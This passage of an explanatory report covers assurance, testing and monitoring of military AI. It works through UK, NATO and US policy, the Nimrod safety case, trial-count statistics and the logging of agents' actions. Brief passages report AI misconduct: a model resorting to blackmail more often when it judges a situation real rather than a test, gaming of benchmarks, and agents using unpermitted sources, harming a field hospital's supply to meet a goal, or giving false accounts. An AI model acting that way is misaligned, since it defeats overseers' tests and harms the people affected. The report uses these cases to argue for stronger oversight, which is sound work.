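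JSP 936 also created the Responsible AI Senior Officer, a senior leader in each part of the ministry who answers for how it adopts AI. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. Each organisation's board sends the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence. The officers set up processes, training and routes for raising concerns. They do not test or certify systems, and others are responsible for assuring individual systems. Large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check on the ethics work. Every project has risk owners, who must judge whether the evidence is adequate. Some organisations have added Responsible AI Officers at working level, whose duties can include reporting AI incidents.

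MOD acknowledges that much of this is still an aim. The directive's cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are unfinished. *Laying the Groundwork* reports that work to turn the policy into guidance for particular uses was still under way in October 2025, and that every officer's statement cited a shortage of qualified staff. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams that Dstl helped to produce, the directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not open to the public.

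The Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners, published in 2026, gives more practical help. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes its templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose and weaknesses, and system cards, which do the same for everything around the model. But a June 2026 analysis by Cockburn and Farrow, summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identified eight areas in which the directive is hard to apply, including managing the evidence and judging whether it is adequate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the duties to monitor a model and to assure it after changes have not yet become concrete contract terms. The supplier of the brigade's aid might therefore have no obligation to announce an update, and the last row of the table would depend on the supplier's goodwill.

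### NATO's standard and the American toolkits

NATO has six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO calls them a baseline for its members, some of which have their own principles. In February 2023 NATO's review board began turning them into a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check their projects (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard*, 2023). The board planned to finish by the end of that year, but in November 2024 MOD still described the standard as under development. Until members have a finished standard, each ally decides how much weight to give another's assurance of a shared system. Under JSP 936, a British officer must be satisfied that a foreign system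 meets British policy before British forces use it.

In 2020 the US defence department adopted five principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The CDAO supplies toolkits and testing guidance to help programme offices apply them. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) examines an imagined targeting programme that follows the department's route for buying software. It finds that the route's core testing rules cover AI testing explicitly only when combined with the CDAO's supplementary guidance, so an office that read the core rules alone would miss much of what a tester needs to know about AI.

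Principles such as "equitable" are hard to test because they don't specify what to measure. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin of the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the offices responsible for Responsible AI policy work with engineers and programme offices to turn each principle into measures that testers can apply. For the vehicle aid, "equitable" might become a single limit, applied in every district, on how often the aid marks civilian vehicles as military. A tester could then fail the aid if it mislabels 1% of the buses in one town but 9% of the farm trucks in the next.

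A number like that can still miss the principle's purpose, and someone has to decide whether the limit is 2% or 5%. Wallin expects the measures to differ greatly between kinds of system, and suggests that testers share case studies. Wallin also suggests that they keep revising the measures with operators, since a system that scores well on technical measures may still perform badly on a mission. Contracts should also require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI, so that testers do not overlook "hidden AI".

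The British approach is firmer about who must produce evidence and who must accept the risk. Someone still has to make the choice that Wallin describes, because MOD deliberately provides no scale of dependability, and the project itself would have to set the 90% in the brigade's top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes an approach for the US department that is closer to the British model. It centres on explicit claims and has three phases, in which a program prepares for assurance, establishes it and then maintains it.

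### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case, and BAE Systems did much of the work. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes this to a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the case became a matter of ticking boxes. The case left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and it missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave thought the case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.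 In a 2013 speech to the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference, he said the exercise had produced a large amount of paper saying that the aircraft was safe, when it manifestly was not.

This is a serious objection to assurance cases in general. The person who writes one usually works for an organisation that wants the answer to be yes, and a structured argument for a conclusion already reached looks much like an honest one. An assurance case may even do harm if a thick file reassures a commander who would have been wary of an untested system. People can also assume that an AI system is "safe anyway". Maven Smart System's many users show only that the platform is popular and that it runs, but they could easily be mistaken for evidence that its recommendations are sound.

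One response is to have someone independent look for flaws in the case. After the review, the government set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate defence aviation independently. DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, counts this among the review's most significant results. For AI, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype method for outside reviewers. In early trials, professionals who knew the subject area were able to learn the method and used it to identify risks, so some reviewers could come from outside AI.

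An independent reviewer is not enough if that reviewer lacks the power to reject the case. Powell and Oswald (2024), who want assurance cases at the centre of AI purchases for UK national security, also warn that the process becomes rubber-stamping if the buyer does not examine the supplier's case hard enough. Workshops on the 2022 proposal for autonomous machinery identified a related difficulty. Auditors lack objective criteria for accepting a case, so two of them may disagree, and they need expertise in both safety and data science.

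Authors can also record their doubts. Dstl advises them to look for negative evidence by trying to make the system misbehave, and suspects that anyone who finds none has not looked hard enough. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", a title that would not presume the system is safe. But listing doubts is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case already contained a long list of open hazards. Each doubt also needs an owner and a deadline, and the top claim has to stay unproven until the doubt is resolved.

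Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, wanted safety cases to be a continuing dialogue between operator and regulator. The Military Aviation Authority quotes him with approval, but admits in its manual that later cases were, all too often, still collections of evidence that wasn't connected to a claim. The problem evidently persisted after a public inquiry and the arrival of a new regulator.

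Revising the case after each change is more necessary for AI systems than it was for the Nimrod, and it takes more work. A well-organised case reduces that work but can't eliminate it. When the model changes, reviewers have to recheck the claims about performance but not the claim about the images. Even so, if a supplier changes the model every two weeks and a review takes eight, the reviewers will approve a version that the supplier has already replaced four times.

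## Quality control before fielding: what tests can show

Nearly every line of the brigade's assurance case depended on a test result. Quality control means the checks used to decide whether a version of a system is good enough to field. For military systems, most of these checks are tests, which armed forces run under a formal process called test and evaluation. A good result proves less than most people expect, partly because of how testers have to work and partly because of simple arithmetic.

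### From the conditions of use to a decision

Testers start by defining the conditions of use, because they can't test a claim like "finds vehicles in all weathers" until someone specifies which weather conditions it covers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists vague, incomplete and untestable requirements among the main difficulties. It recommends having testers present while officials write the requirements.

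The next step is to choose measures. Suppose 100 vehicles are in view and the brigade's aid draws 120 boxes, 90 of them around real vehicles. Its recall, the share of real vehicles that it marks, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 75%. Engineers can usually raise one at the expense of the other by changing how readily the aid draws a box, so a buyer needs both figures. Open-ended work such as drafting plans is harder to score. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the department has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks (shared sets of tasks with a scoring method) for AI, and the gap is widest for open-ended uses. Whatever the measure, Pistillo and Stix want agencies to write down the results they expect before they see any, so that the pass mark isn't adjusted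 to fit the score.

Engineers then test the model on its own, using thousands of labelled images that its developer has never had. These tests are cheap and show the conditions in which performance starts to break down. The Department of Defense advises testers to run their expensive trials close to those conditions, because they learn little from conditions in which the model always succeeds or always fails.

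Testing the whole system includes the camera, the radio link and the display. A model that reads sharp pictures may make more errors once a weak link has compressed them, and a correct box is useless if it appears after the lorry has left. Analysis can reveal some problems before any test triggers them. In one case in the guidebook, a team studied an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network (a kind of model that learns from examples). They mapped who or what gave each command, and asked what would happen if a command was missing, harmful, badly timed or the wrong length. Although the required airworthiness and safety reviews had already taken place, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between human and software. These findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The department cautions that the quality of such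 an analysis varies with the skill of the people doing it.

The system then needs a trial with its operators. For example, analysts working alone might find 85 of 100 vehicles, the aid alone 90, and analysts with the aid 88. In this case the aid helps the analysts, but they reject some of its correct detections and so do worse than the software alone. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a test system that could make this comparison. The unit wanted to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone, Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*.

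Testers also attack the system as an enemy might, using decoys, false signals or hostile text. Passing these tests shows only that the system can withstand the tricks its testers thought of, and a real enemy may think of others.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the testers' judgement of the data from the decision to field a system. That decision also depends on operational need, cost and schedule, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it. Under what the guidebook calls task-based certification, they can approve the system for one task at a time, much as a trainee pilot qualifies. The brigade might use the system to spot lorries on dry ground but keep looking for missile launchers by eye.

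### Developmental tests, operational tests and a dogfight

Most of the early steps belong to developmental testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that contractors and the government both conduct developmental testing, but only the government conducts operational testing. This restriction makes sense because a company has an incentive to choose test conditions that favor its product.

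Developmental and operational tests also tend to find different faults. In a developmental test, engineers can change one thing at a time and trace an error to its cause. An operational test involves tired crews, poor radio links and an opposing force that chooses its own tactics, so it can expose problems that nobody thought to look for. But operational tests are slow and expensive, and few programmes can afford many of them.

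The Department of Defense describes simulators that run faster than real time and could put a system through trillions of scenarios. They can do this only by simplifying the world, so the department treats simulation as a complement to live testing. Testers should run some of the same cases both ways. If the results disagree, the error is usually in the simulation.

An autonomous dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, shows how results in simulation and in flight can differ. The program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft, with an experienced test pilot on board who could switch it off. According to Josh Wallin of CNAS, whose account appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation led test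 pilots to shut the program off right at the start of a test.

The simulation had measured whether the software won, without modelling a pilot on board. It is unclear from Wallin's account whether the manoeuvres were dangerous in ways that the simulator ignored or were sound tactics that alarmed people trained to fly differently. Wallin treats the episode as a problem of user acceptance and concludes that developers should involve operators long before operational testing. The programme recovered, and DARPA announced in 2024 that its software had flown practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 without the safety pilots having to switch it off.

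### How many clean trials are enough

A system that has never failed in testing still has some failure rate. If it fails once in 1,000 attempts, it will nearly always get through the first ten. For a true failure rate p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in 20. After 30 clean trials the bound is 9.5%, so the system might still fail almost one time in ten. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and showing one below 0.1% takes 2,995. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by n.)

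Even a good system will often fail a test that allows no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so a buyer who insists on a clean run will reject most systems of that quality. Allowing one failure is fairer, but the test then needs 473 trials to support the same claim. Letting the supplier repeat the test until it has no failures is much worse, because a bad system will eventually pass.

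Tests are particularly weak when they include few examples of an important object. In the brigade's test, the old model found 18 of 20 missile launchers, or 90%, but a model that finds only 72% in the long run would do at least that well about one time in 20. Even if the old model had found all 20, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been 14%.

A failure rate is also an average over the conditions the testers chose. Suppose the aid has to work in ten kinds of terrain and gets through 300 trials without a failure, 30 in each. The average rate is below 1% if real work has the same mix of terrain. But the upper bound for any one terrain is 9.5%, and that is the relevant figure for a brigade posted to the marshes. Showing that the rate is below 1% in every terrain would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and they would have to be repeated every month if a new model arrived monthly.

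| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials in one terrain | In each of ten terrains, total | Ten terrains and a new model every month, total for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 | 3,480 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 35,880 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,950 | 359,400 |

Even these totals are too low for a tester who wants 95% confidence in the ten results taken together, which requires 528 trials in each terrain. If the true failure rate were 1% in all ten terrains, the system would have about a 40% chance of passing all 299 trials in at least one of them by luck.

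Whether such numbers are a problem depends on how long each trial takes. A trial of the model alone is one image, and a computer can process 2,990 images in about an hour. A trial of the whole system with its crew might be a flight. At five flights a day, 2,990 flights take 598 days, and the supplier would have issued 19 more models by then.

The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. Testers choose the combinations that reveal the most about the rest, and assume that similar situations give similar results. That assumption works well for a wing, because its lift changes smoothly with speed. A trained model's behavior may not be governed by any comparable physics, so passing tests at noon and dusk is weaker evidence about how it will perform at three in the afternoon than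 an aircraft engineer would expect.

The formula also requires the trials to be independent. Three hundred consecutive frames of drone video, about ten seconds' worth, show the same lorry from almost the same angle. They are closer to one trial than to 300, so counting them as 300 greatly overstates the evidence.

### Agents that remember

Software agents make independence harder to achieve. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Two of these assumptions are that repeated trials are independent and that test evidence stays current until somebody declares a change.

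Agents are hard to test partly because they work through a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake about 82% of the time, if errors are independent. Real errors tend to lead to more errors, so that figure is only a rough guide. Grading only the final answer can also miss problems in the earlier steps. For example, an agent may reach a good plan after consulting a source it had no permission to use.

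Sorting the test cases also gets harder. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, separately, taking away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups cases by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might try only the harmless one.

Memory can also make an agent's trials depend on one another. If an agent handles 299 requests in a row, a wrong conclusion it stores after the fifth may affect the other 294. Wiping its memory before each request would make the trials more nearly independent, but the testers would then be measuring an agent that nobody intends to use, because memory is much of what makes it useful. A better design starts many fresh copies, runs each through weeks of simulated work and counts each copy as one trial, though this again leaves the testers with a small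 sample.

Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent manages supplies well". Narrower claims may hold up as methods mature, such as that the agent cannot order more than 500 tyres without a signature because a separate program blocks the order. Testers can check the blocking program on its own and measure how much the agent's plans vary between runs. Richard and colleagues also list the assumption that a human supervisor has the understanding and time to step in, but they leave assessing it to later work. These limits apply to systems that armed forces are already adopting. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, and promised to test it rigorously.

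### When the model recognises the test

This arithmetic assumes that a system behaves in use as it did under test. The brigade's image model has no concept of test or use, but a frontier language model may. Claude Opus 4, for example, resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it judged the situation to be real. If such a model behaves well whenever it takes its situation for a test, 299 clean trials put a bound only on its failure rate in those situations. Even three million clean trials would only tighten that bound, without showing how often the model fails when it takes the situation to be real.

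Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model is inclined to behave as intended. Evaluations can only catch it behaving badly. They compare evaluation to a background check on a job applicant, where a bad record is a good reason not to hire but a clean one is only mildly reassuring. They recommend that operational testing begin with unclassified information, few permissions and low stakes, and increase all three gradually. Operational testers would refer any worrying behaviour back to the developmental testers. This approach limits the harm from misjudging a model, though good conduct at one level of responsibility is still imperfect evidence of how it will behave at the next.

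A supplier can train a model on the test questions, which raises the score without improving the work. The Defense Innovation Unit asked for benchmarks with "gaming resistance", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this kind of cheating, but it does much less about a model that can detect a test even when the questions are new to it.

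### What survives an update

New models arrive often, and sometimes all at once. Two joined the Pentagon's staff portal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, officials were preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). US policy calls for fielding new models within 30 days of their release. Testers would never catch up if they had to start from nothing each time, so it matters how much of their earlier work they can reuse.

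After an update, testers can keep the conditions of use, the measures, the pass marks and, in the brigade's case, the labelled images, because these describe the job. Results for parts that the update didn't change, such as the camera, also stand, though the testers have to check that the new model works with them. They also have to restart the count of clean trials from zero.

When the change is small, such as when the supplier has retrained the same model with a few more pictures, testers can do a partial retest. They can run both versions on 10,000 images and look closely at the ones where the versions disagree. They can also use statistical methods to give the old results partial weight, if they can defend the assumption that the two versions are alike. They cannot defend that assumption for another company's model. They also need to repeat the attacks, because a decoy that failed against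 one model may fool another.

The guidebook reproduces rules for autonomous weapons from a US directive. Every change after the first operational test needs enough testing to show that critical safety features have not got worse. A new operating mode needs tests of its own, and a change in how the weapon moves between modes may require another operational test of the whole system.

Good design can reduce the amount of testing required. If engineers keep flight-control software strictly separate from the rest, a change to the mapping software needs only a light check. They can also add an onboard monitor that blocks unsafe actions, whichever model proposes them. Where testers have validated such a monitor, the Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the model. Both measures depend on early design decisions, and neither corrects a wrong target list.

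In a request named MYSTIC DEPOT, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system that would automate much of the remaining testing. Companies had less than two weeks to respond. The system would run any supplier's model against the government's own tasks as soon as the model appeared, in classified and unclassified settings, with simulated network failures and automated attacks. Several programmes would share it. A working version would make it quick to test a model alone, but it could not speed up the analysts' work in a trial with operators.

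Units might do some of that checking themselves. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects updates in "hours and days, not months and years" and doubts that every one can go back to a central test facility during a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he suggested giving units their own qualified AI testers. A tester could run an updated system on 290 stored images from ten terrains in an afternoon. A test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above 10% in each terrain, but that is enough to catch a badly broken update before a patrol relies on it.

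Unannounced changes are the hardest to manage. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of shipping in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. Over time, the agent mixes its own earlier guesses with real observations. Its behaviour has changed since it was tested, but nothing prompts a retest because its version number is the same. They propose setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

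### What US policy requires

The guidebook is dated September 2025. Officials held their first workshop on the subject in 2015 and planned to publish in 2024, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page. The guidebook covers machines that act physically and excludes decision aids and business software, so it does not cover Maven Smart System or the staff portal. A companion guidebook covers AI more generally.

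Guidance of this kind is generally optional, so GAO examined binding policies instead. Its auditors compared them with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using detailed virtual copies of the product, and collecting users' views throughout. Policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The auditors found the same gap in documents from the programmes they selected. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

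GAO reviewed rules for weapons in general, so its findings do not show that any particular AI system was poorly tested. They do suggest that many programmes can still wait until late in development before giving testers and users much say. That is awkward for AI, given that the 79 major programmes in an earlier GAO review expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. In a November 2025 memo, the defence secretary ordered both more adaptable testing and less test oversight, months after another memo had ordered staff cuts at DOT&E. The November memo came too late for GAO to assess.

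### Which faults only use will reveal

The case for having more people who can detect AI faults starts from the premise that some faults show only in use. For rare faults, that premise is very hard to dispute. If an aid mislabels one image in 5,000, a test of 2,995 images has a 55% chance of missing the error, in which case the testers could correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate. A headquarters that uses the aid on 200,000 images a week would encounter the error about 40 times in the first week. The Department of Defense also considers it often impossible to test a system completely before fielding, notes that many of the worst failures are very infrequent, and wants testing to continue after a system enters service.

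The premise is even stronger for agents that accumulate memory and for models that behave differently when tested, because the behaviour in question may not occur until the system is in use.

The premise is weaker for faults that reach users because nobody ran an obvious test. If an aid fails in snow and the brigade's region has snow every winter, the remedy is to test the aid on 299 pictures of vehicles in snow. This costs far less than teaching thousands of soldiers to spot the problem, and nobody has to rely on the aid in a blizzard first. Some of the faults that now appear in use are of this kind, and better testing would reduce their number. Nobody knows how many there are, so an armed force cannot use the premise to decide how to divide its money between testers and operators.

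An error that appears in use may also go unnoticed. The headquarters' 40 bad labels are scattered among 200,000 images, and each looks to the analyst much like the correct labels around it.

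## Monitoring a system in use

Nobody is likely to find those 40 bad labels by looking at images one at a time. Someone has to draw a sample from the whole week's work, determine what each image really shows, and count the errors. This is part of monitoring, the continued measurement of a system's inputs, outputs and errors after an armed force fields it.

Monitoring uses many of the same measures as testing, but a monitoring team can't choose the conditions as a tester can. It also differs from having a person approve each output. An analyst who deletes the label "truck" from a haystack corrects one image, but someone has to count these deletions to notice that they have doubled since the last update.

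Methods for monitoring AI systems in use are still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few validated methods and no settled vocabulary. Accuracy falls under only one of their six categories of monitoring. Another covers whether the service keeps running, since an aid can be right about every image it receives while a broken relay stops half the images from reaching it. Some respondents to GAO's survey did not know whether continuous monitoring would take place.

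### From the log to the fallback

Monitoring starts with a log. For the brigade's aid, each entry should hold the image, the boxes the aid drew, the time, the model version and anything the analyst changed. Without the version number, it would be hard to tell whether a rise in errors came from an update or from snow. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that logs are often spread over many machines. The drone might keep one, the server another and the analyst's display a third. If their clocks differ by a few minutes, somebody has to work out which correction belongs to which image.

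Software can check for unfamiliar inputs without anyone having to know the right answers. It compares this week's images with those from the acceptance test, perhaps on brightness or object size, and flags large differences. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, warns that such checks can flag changes that don't harm performance. They can also miss harmful ones. If the enemy starts moving missiles in ordinary bread vans, the images will look the same as before even though the right answer has changed.

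The brigade needs a labelled sample of outputs to catch that. An analyst marks the vehicles in a random selection of images without seeing the aid's answers, and someone compares the two sets of marks. The selection must include images in which the aid found nothing, because checking only the boxes it drew will show how many are wrong but not how many vehicles it missed. User complaints are no substitute, because, as one workshop participant pointed out, pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people.

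The brigade also has to decide in advance how many errors should set off an alarm. Otherwise its staff will be arguing about whether 84% is acceptable after the figure has already fallen that far. The alarm should go to a named person, with a deputy for nights and leave, and both should know what they may do without asking permission. Rao and colleagues recorded "If anything is found, who can act on it?" as one of the questions still open.

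That person needs a fallback. Before a system is fielded, Browne and Bailey would check that it has a fallback or "kill switch", version control, and channels for operators to report problems. The right fallback depends on the cause. After a bad update, the brigade can return to the earlier version if somebody kept a copy and it still works with the current camera. That won't help against new camouflage, which the earlier version never learned either. In that case the brigade can restrict the aid to conditions where it still works, or have analysts search without it. A headquarters that receives 200,000 images a week can't search them all by hand, so it would have to stop watching some roads, and it is better to choose which ones before an alarm.

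### How many outputs to check

Suppose an image aid gave the right answer for 90% of images when the brigade accepted it, and now does so for 80%. The brigade wants an 80% chance of noticing the drop from one sample. It will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm when accuracy hasn't fallen. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for n, the number of outputs that someone must check independently:

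n ≥ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the accepted error rate, 0.10, and p₁ is the rate the brigade wants to detect, 0.20. The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of noticing. The square roots reflect how much the count of errors varies by luck, before and after the drop. The sample has to be large enough for the gap between the two rates to stand out from that luck:

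n ≥ [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

The formula is an approximation, because errors come in whole numbers. By exact calculation, an alarm at 12 errors in 69 checks would catch the drop only 75% of the time. NIST's correction adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) checks, which is ten here. With 79 checks and an alarm at 13 errors, the brigade has an 82% chance of noticing the drop and a false-alarm rate just under 5%. The approximation also works only when enough errors are expected, which by one NIST rule means at least 50 checks if the normal error rate is 10%, and 500 if it is 1%.

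Smaller drops need far more checks. The hours in the table assume five minutes an image.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Checks by the formula | With the correction | Analyst hours, without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 79 | 6 |
| 85% | 253 | 273 | 21 |
| 88% | 1,471 | 1,521 | 123 |
| 89% | 5,728 | 5,828 | 477 |

Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 21 times as many checks as detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, because the number of checks grows roughly with the inverse square of the drop's size. A two-point drop is therefore too small for most units to find quickly by hand.

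A small overall drop can also hide a large local one. Suppose the brigade's images come equally from ten districts, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in one of them. Overall accuracy is then 89%, and detecting that one-point drop would take more than 5,700 checks. Checking 69 images from each district, 690 in all, would probably reveal the problem. But with ten separate comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

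A brigade that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week should expect two or three false alarms a year, and its staff may start to ignore the alarms. Cutting the rate to 1% would reduce that to about one every two years but raise the sample from 69 to about 107. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the same trade-offs for hospitals between false alarms, delay, the cost of labelling cases and how finely to divide them.

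### What war does to the sample

An army often never learns what was under the camouflage net, whereas a hospital may eventually learn whether a patient had the disease. If aircraft bomb the spot, later pictures may show only a burnt shape, and a vehicle that the aid missed may drive away. The army also tends to learn the truth only about places that the aid pointed to, since those are where people look. To check the aid's answers, two analysts can label an image independently, or troops who capture the ground can inspect it. The brigade could also use images of its own lorries, whose positions it knows, although these would not show how well the aid handles enemy camouflage.

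*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) tested two detectors that need no new labels. They learn from the original labelled data and then monitor a deployed model from outside. On a scale where 1 means no missed drift and no false alarms, they scored up to 0.94 on data for locating devices and up to 1.00 on data about faulty radio links. These are excellent results, but nobody was trying to fool the detectors in these data sets. An enemy might learn which changes set off the alarm and avoid them, or might set it off on purpose so that the brigade switches off an aid that is working well.

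Broken data links bias the sample as well as shrinking it. A drone that the enemy jams or shoots down sends back no log, so most of the images that reach the monitoring team may come from quiet sectors. The aid could look 90% accurate because the count leaves out the places where it fails. Software on the drone can help by storing short summaries until the link returns, but these are lost if the drone is destroyed. The monitoring team should therefore treat a sudden lack of data from one sector as a reason to investigate it.

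Many systems also produce few cases. A unit that uses an aid on 20 images a week needs about four weeks to collect 79 cases, and about a year and a half to collect 1,521. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Several units can collect cases faster by pooling their results, if their terrain and their versions of the model are similar.

Secrecy can make pooling difficult. Workshop participants asked Rao and colleagues how to monitor a system on a network with no outside connection. The supplier's engineers may know best how to read the logs but have no clearance to see them. The logs are also worth stealing, because a list of every place a headquarters asked about would reveal much about its plans.

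### Watching the pattern instead of the shot

Some people think armed forces should rely on monitoring for much of what they now expect from human approval. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues that a last-second override is least reliable in combat, where time is short and mistakes are often irreversible. Santoro wants operators to watch for signs of systemic breakdown, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements or a run of odd outputs, instead of second-guessing individual decisions under fire. Commanders and designers would decide beforehand how many missed threats to risk in order to spare civilians.

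In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one approaching. They judge whether it is dangerous by how it moves, the time of day and whether it behaves like local traffic. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is acting on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to kill someone.

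Santoro anticipates the objection that every fight is too novel for a model trained on past ones. The essay's reply is that a lone operator under pressure would do no better, and that rules made in advance matter most in unfamiliar situations. This is a fair reply when the operator has seconds to act and no more information than the system, as in some air defence. It is much weaker when the operator has information the system lacks. A soldier may have heard on the radio that a clinic is sending a white van, and the model may not have access to that message. In a planned strike, staff may also have hours to request a new photograph. The outdated record behind the Minab strike was the kind of error that checking a single target could catch, even though the overall pattern of strikes looked normal.

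A pattern also takes time to appear. If a force applied the brigade's rule to engagements, it would get no alarm until the thirteenth wrongful engagement. No commander should wait that long, so one confirmed grave error has to be enough to restrict the system and start a review. The two Patriot shootdowns were far too few for a statistical test, but they were ten days apart, which left time to act after the first.

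The proposal also depends on some of the judgements that it would make less central, because someone has to decide that particular engagements were wrong before anyone can count them. Richard and colleagues want forces to record each time an operator rejects a recommendation, and why. In combat, such records may be among the few labels available, and forces will stop getting them if operators stop assessing individual recommendations. Watching for breakdown is also hard, since people who only monitor automation tend to notice its failures late. It is better for operators to assess individual recommendations and watch for breakdown where time allows. Santoro's text allows this, because it rejects the override as the main safeguard but does not call for a ban on it.

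US policy permits either arrangement. Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify when a person must exercise that judgment. Santoro would hold designers, buyers and commanders responsible according to their part, using the distinctions that military law already draws between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Monitoring records would help to draw those distinctions, for example by showing whether a commander kept using a system after three alarms or never received any.

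### Records of what an agent did

One log entry per image is nearly enough to monitor a model that labels images. Monitoring an agent requires a more detailed log, because the agent may read a dozen sources, write itself notes and send several orders before anyone sees a result. Suppose an officer tells a supply agent to get fuel to the northern depot before the bridge closes, and the agent does so by cancelling a delivery to a field hospital. A monitoring team that checked only whether the fuel arrived on time would count this as a success.

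To find out whether an agent misunderstood an order, the team needs the officer's exact words and the agent's interpretation of them. If the agent has to restate its task before acting, the officer might read "deliver fuel by 18:00; other deliveries may wait" and correct it before the other deliveries are delayed. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes also checking the agent's interpretations before fielding. Operators would write down what they mean by typical orders, and testers would compare that with how the agent interprets them, including when an adversary has tampered with the agent's context.

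An agent can give a correct restatement and still act wrongly, so the log should also record every command the agent issued, its result and the permission that allowed it. A separate program should keep this log, because an agent's own account may be false. The log should include refused attempts, because somebody should find out why an agent tried 40 times to open a file it has no right to see, even if it has done no damage yet. It should also show which notes the agent read or wrote, where each piece of information came from, and which tasks the agent passed to other agents.

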